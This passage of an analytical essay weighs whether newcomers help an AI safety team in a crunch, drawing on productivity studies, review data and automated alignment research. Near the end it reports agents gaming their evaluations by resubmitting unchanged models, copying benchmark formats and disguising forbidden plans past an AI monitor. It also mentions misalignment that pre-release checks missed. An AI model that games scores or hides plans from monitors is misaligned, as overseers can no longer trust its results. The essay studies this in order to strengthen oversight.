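The best-known randomized trial cannot answer this question because it included no newcomers and its tools are long out of date. In that trial, run by METR in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on projects they had known for five years on average, and AI made them 19% slower. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. A useful experiment would give current agents to some new and some established members of the same safety team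 and withhold them from the others, but members would probably refuse to work without AI there too.

There is better evidence that incumbents' output has risen. Epoch AI, a research organization, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

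DX, by contrast, found that new hires who used AI daily merged up to 55% more than longer-serving engineers who used it less often. That would help a team whose existing members rarely use AI, but this is unlikely to be true of a safety team at a frontier AI company.

This evidence suggests more moderate changes than those in the table. If *r* falls to nine weeks, *p* to 0.7 and *m* to 0.19, the best number of newcomers for a 12-week crunch is twenty, with a gain of 14 person-weeks. Without AI, twenty newcomers would have lost the team 21 person-weeks. The result is sensitive to ramp-up time, since one more week reduces the best number to twelve and the gain to five person-weeks.

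### Review as the new limit

At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

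The share of changes that the company's developers had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. It would miss even more on a safety team, where a wrong evaluation result may show no sign of being wrong.

Public AI research code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations. About 80% of the changes with no trace of AI got a review from a human other than their author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For accounts classed as "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the review rate dropped below 30%. It was only about 50% for these accounts before agents came into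 use, so AI may not explain all of the difference.

Newcomers' work may get the least attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that AI-assisted changes from people with little or no ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Without AI, changes from people who owned none of the code took longer than other changes. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, but a safety team that treated newcomers' work this way would raise *q*, the probability that a serious mistake gets past review, just as *r* appeared to be falling.

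If the team keeps checking everything, the extra output takes up mentors' time. Suppose AI halves the ramp-up but newcomers submit twice as much work, so checking each newcomer's work takes ten hours a week instead of five. With the other values unchanged, *m* rises to 0.375, and the mentor cap falls from twenty to thirteen. The gain at the cap in a 12-week crunch is then 31 person-weeks instead of 57.

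The same kind of bottleneck appears across the software industry. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers and found that successive generations of AI tools had raised commits by a cumulative 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production function with that elasticity and equal weights on both, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

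Extra human effort is worth more when AI has made everything else plentiful, but only if the newcomers can do the work that is holding up the rest. Demirer recommends making teams smaller and then retraining or hiring people for the late stages of a project, such as merging and releasing. On a safety team, the late stages are interpreting results and deciding whether to trust them, which newcomers take longest to learn.

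Liang's model goes further and implies that better AI shrinks the best team. Liang divides human effort into specifying a task, breaking it up, checking the result and correcting errors. As long as a fixed share of the decisions is novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what the human wants, this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort for each unit of work but never remove it, so human judgement plays the part of the indivisible work in Amdahl's law. With *n* people, the time to finish is

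*hW*/*n* + (*b* + *gτ*)*n*,

where *W* is the size of the task, *h* the human effort for each unit of it and *b* the coordination that each person adds. AI multiplies each person's output by *τ*, and *g* is the cost of fitting that output together with everybody else's. The time is shortest when *n* is √(*hW*/(*b* + *gτ*)). With the values Liang chose for illustration, the best team falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that raise output tenfold.

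Most of that fall happens because the task stays the same size while the human effort it requires drops by 90%. This alone would reduce the best team size to 32. A safety team in a crunch has a fixed deadline instead of a fixed task, and usually a long list of evaluations it would run if it could. If the task grew tenfold along with the output, Liang's formula would give a best team size of 58. The model is therefore a weaker argument against newcomers in a crunch than the figure of 18 suggests.

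The effort of fitting the work together does carry over, since it would raise *k*. In the last row of the table, the best number falls from twelve to two if *k* rises from 0.003 to 0.004, and climbs to 33 if *k* drops to 0.002. AI could raise or lower *k*, because colleagues ask each other fewer questions but have more of each other's work to absorb.

Having AI do the reviewing might let a team absorb more newcomers, and it works best where a test can settle whether the work is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such test, and that automating it could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. An AI reviewer is also likely to share blind spots with an AI author, particularly if both are the same model.

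### Agents that do the newcomers' work

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train known bad behaviours out of a model, work that a safety team might otherwise have given to new research engineers. The ten behaviours they chose included deception, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user).

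For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed training methods in parallel and read each other's results. Each attempt trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. A separate evaluator tested each method on three to five benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw, and measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method closed. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. These methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents did not know about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

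Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a proposal and together produced thirty, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, and the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic does not regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Researchers at frontier companies might also have had more time and stronger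 incentives to develop good ideas. Anthropic takes the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues compared thirty runs that started from the researchers' ideas with thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to performance. This suggests that a newcomer who mainly proposes methods for a well-measured problem would add little. It does not mean that human research is dispensable, because all the agents had read the same literature, much of which humans wrote.

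The agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about as much as six and a half hours of one researcher's time, not counting the processors. Net gain doesn't include money, but agents also don't need weeks of ramp-up or have to coordinate with thirty colleagues. Incumbents still have to supply the benchmarks and judge whether the results show what they appear to show.

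This kind of substitution first removes the tasks where newcomers could help most, because agents are strongest at the well-defined tasks that newcomers learn fastest. In a 12-week crunch, twenty transferred engineers with a four-week ramp-up would normally add 83 person-weeks. If agents take those tasks and leave only the design and interpretation of evaluations, the same engineers would need twelve weeks to ramp up and would reduce the team's output by 21 person-weeks. If incumbents are already directing agents, the agents' work is part of the incumbents' output and has already lowered *p*, so a team should not count this effect again.

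### The people still worth adding

An agent needs a score to optimize, so someone has to find the failures that have no score yet. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution. Agents can now search for training methods that improve results on these tests, but they could not do so until people knew what to test. A researcher who is good at finding unmeasured failures may be worth adding even in a short crunch, if they already know how the company's models behave. Former staff and recent fellows are the most likely candidates.

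Specialists, by contrast, are useful for their judgment. The Claude Code team still wants people to review code where expertise matters, such as security-related code, and it now puts less weight on raw output when it hires. A safety team that needs to know whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen may have no incumbent who can judge it quickly. An outside biologist could have a *p* above 1 on that task and need to know little about the company's code.

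Checking the agents themselves may suit newcomers with less experience. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, using an AI monitor to find the cases and another AI review to confirm them. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a team has reason to assign people to read a sample of the transcripts the monitor passed. This reading is easy to split among newcomers, and experienced staff can explain the known kinds of cheating to a group, though newcomers would be less likely to recognize a new kind.

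The hiring managers MATS interviewed still strongly preferred people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and research taste and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Such people already add more in the example. In the last row of the table, twelve newcomers with a *p* of 0.4 add 5 person-weeks. One person with a *p* of 0.8 would add 4.4, and ten would add 41. The head of the team could learn more about a candidate's *p* by giving them a flawed AI-written analysis and seeing which errors they catch than by asking how much code they can produce.
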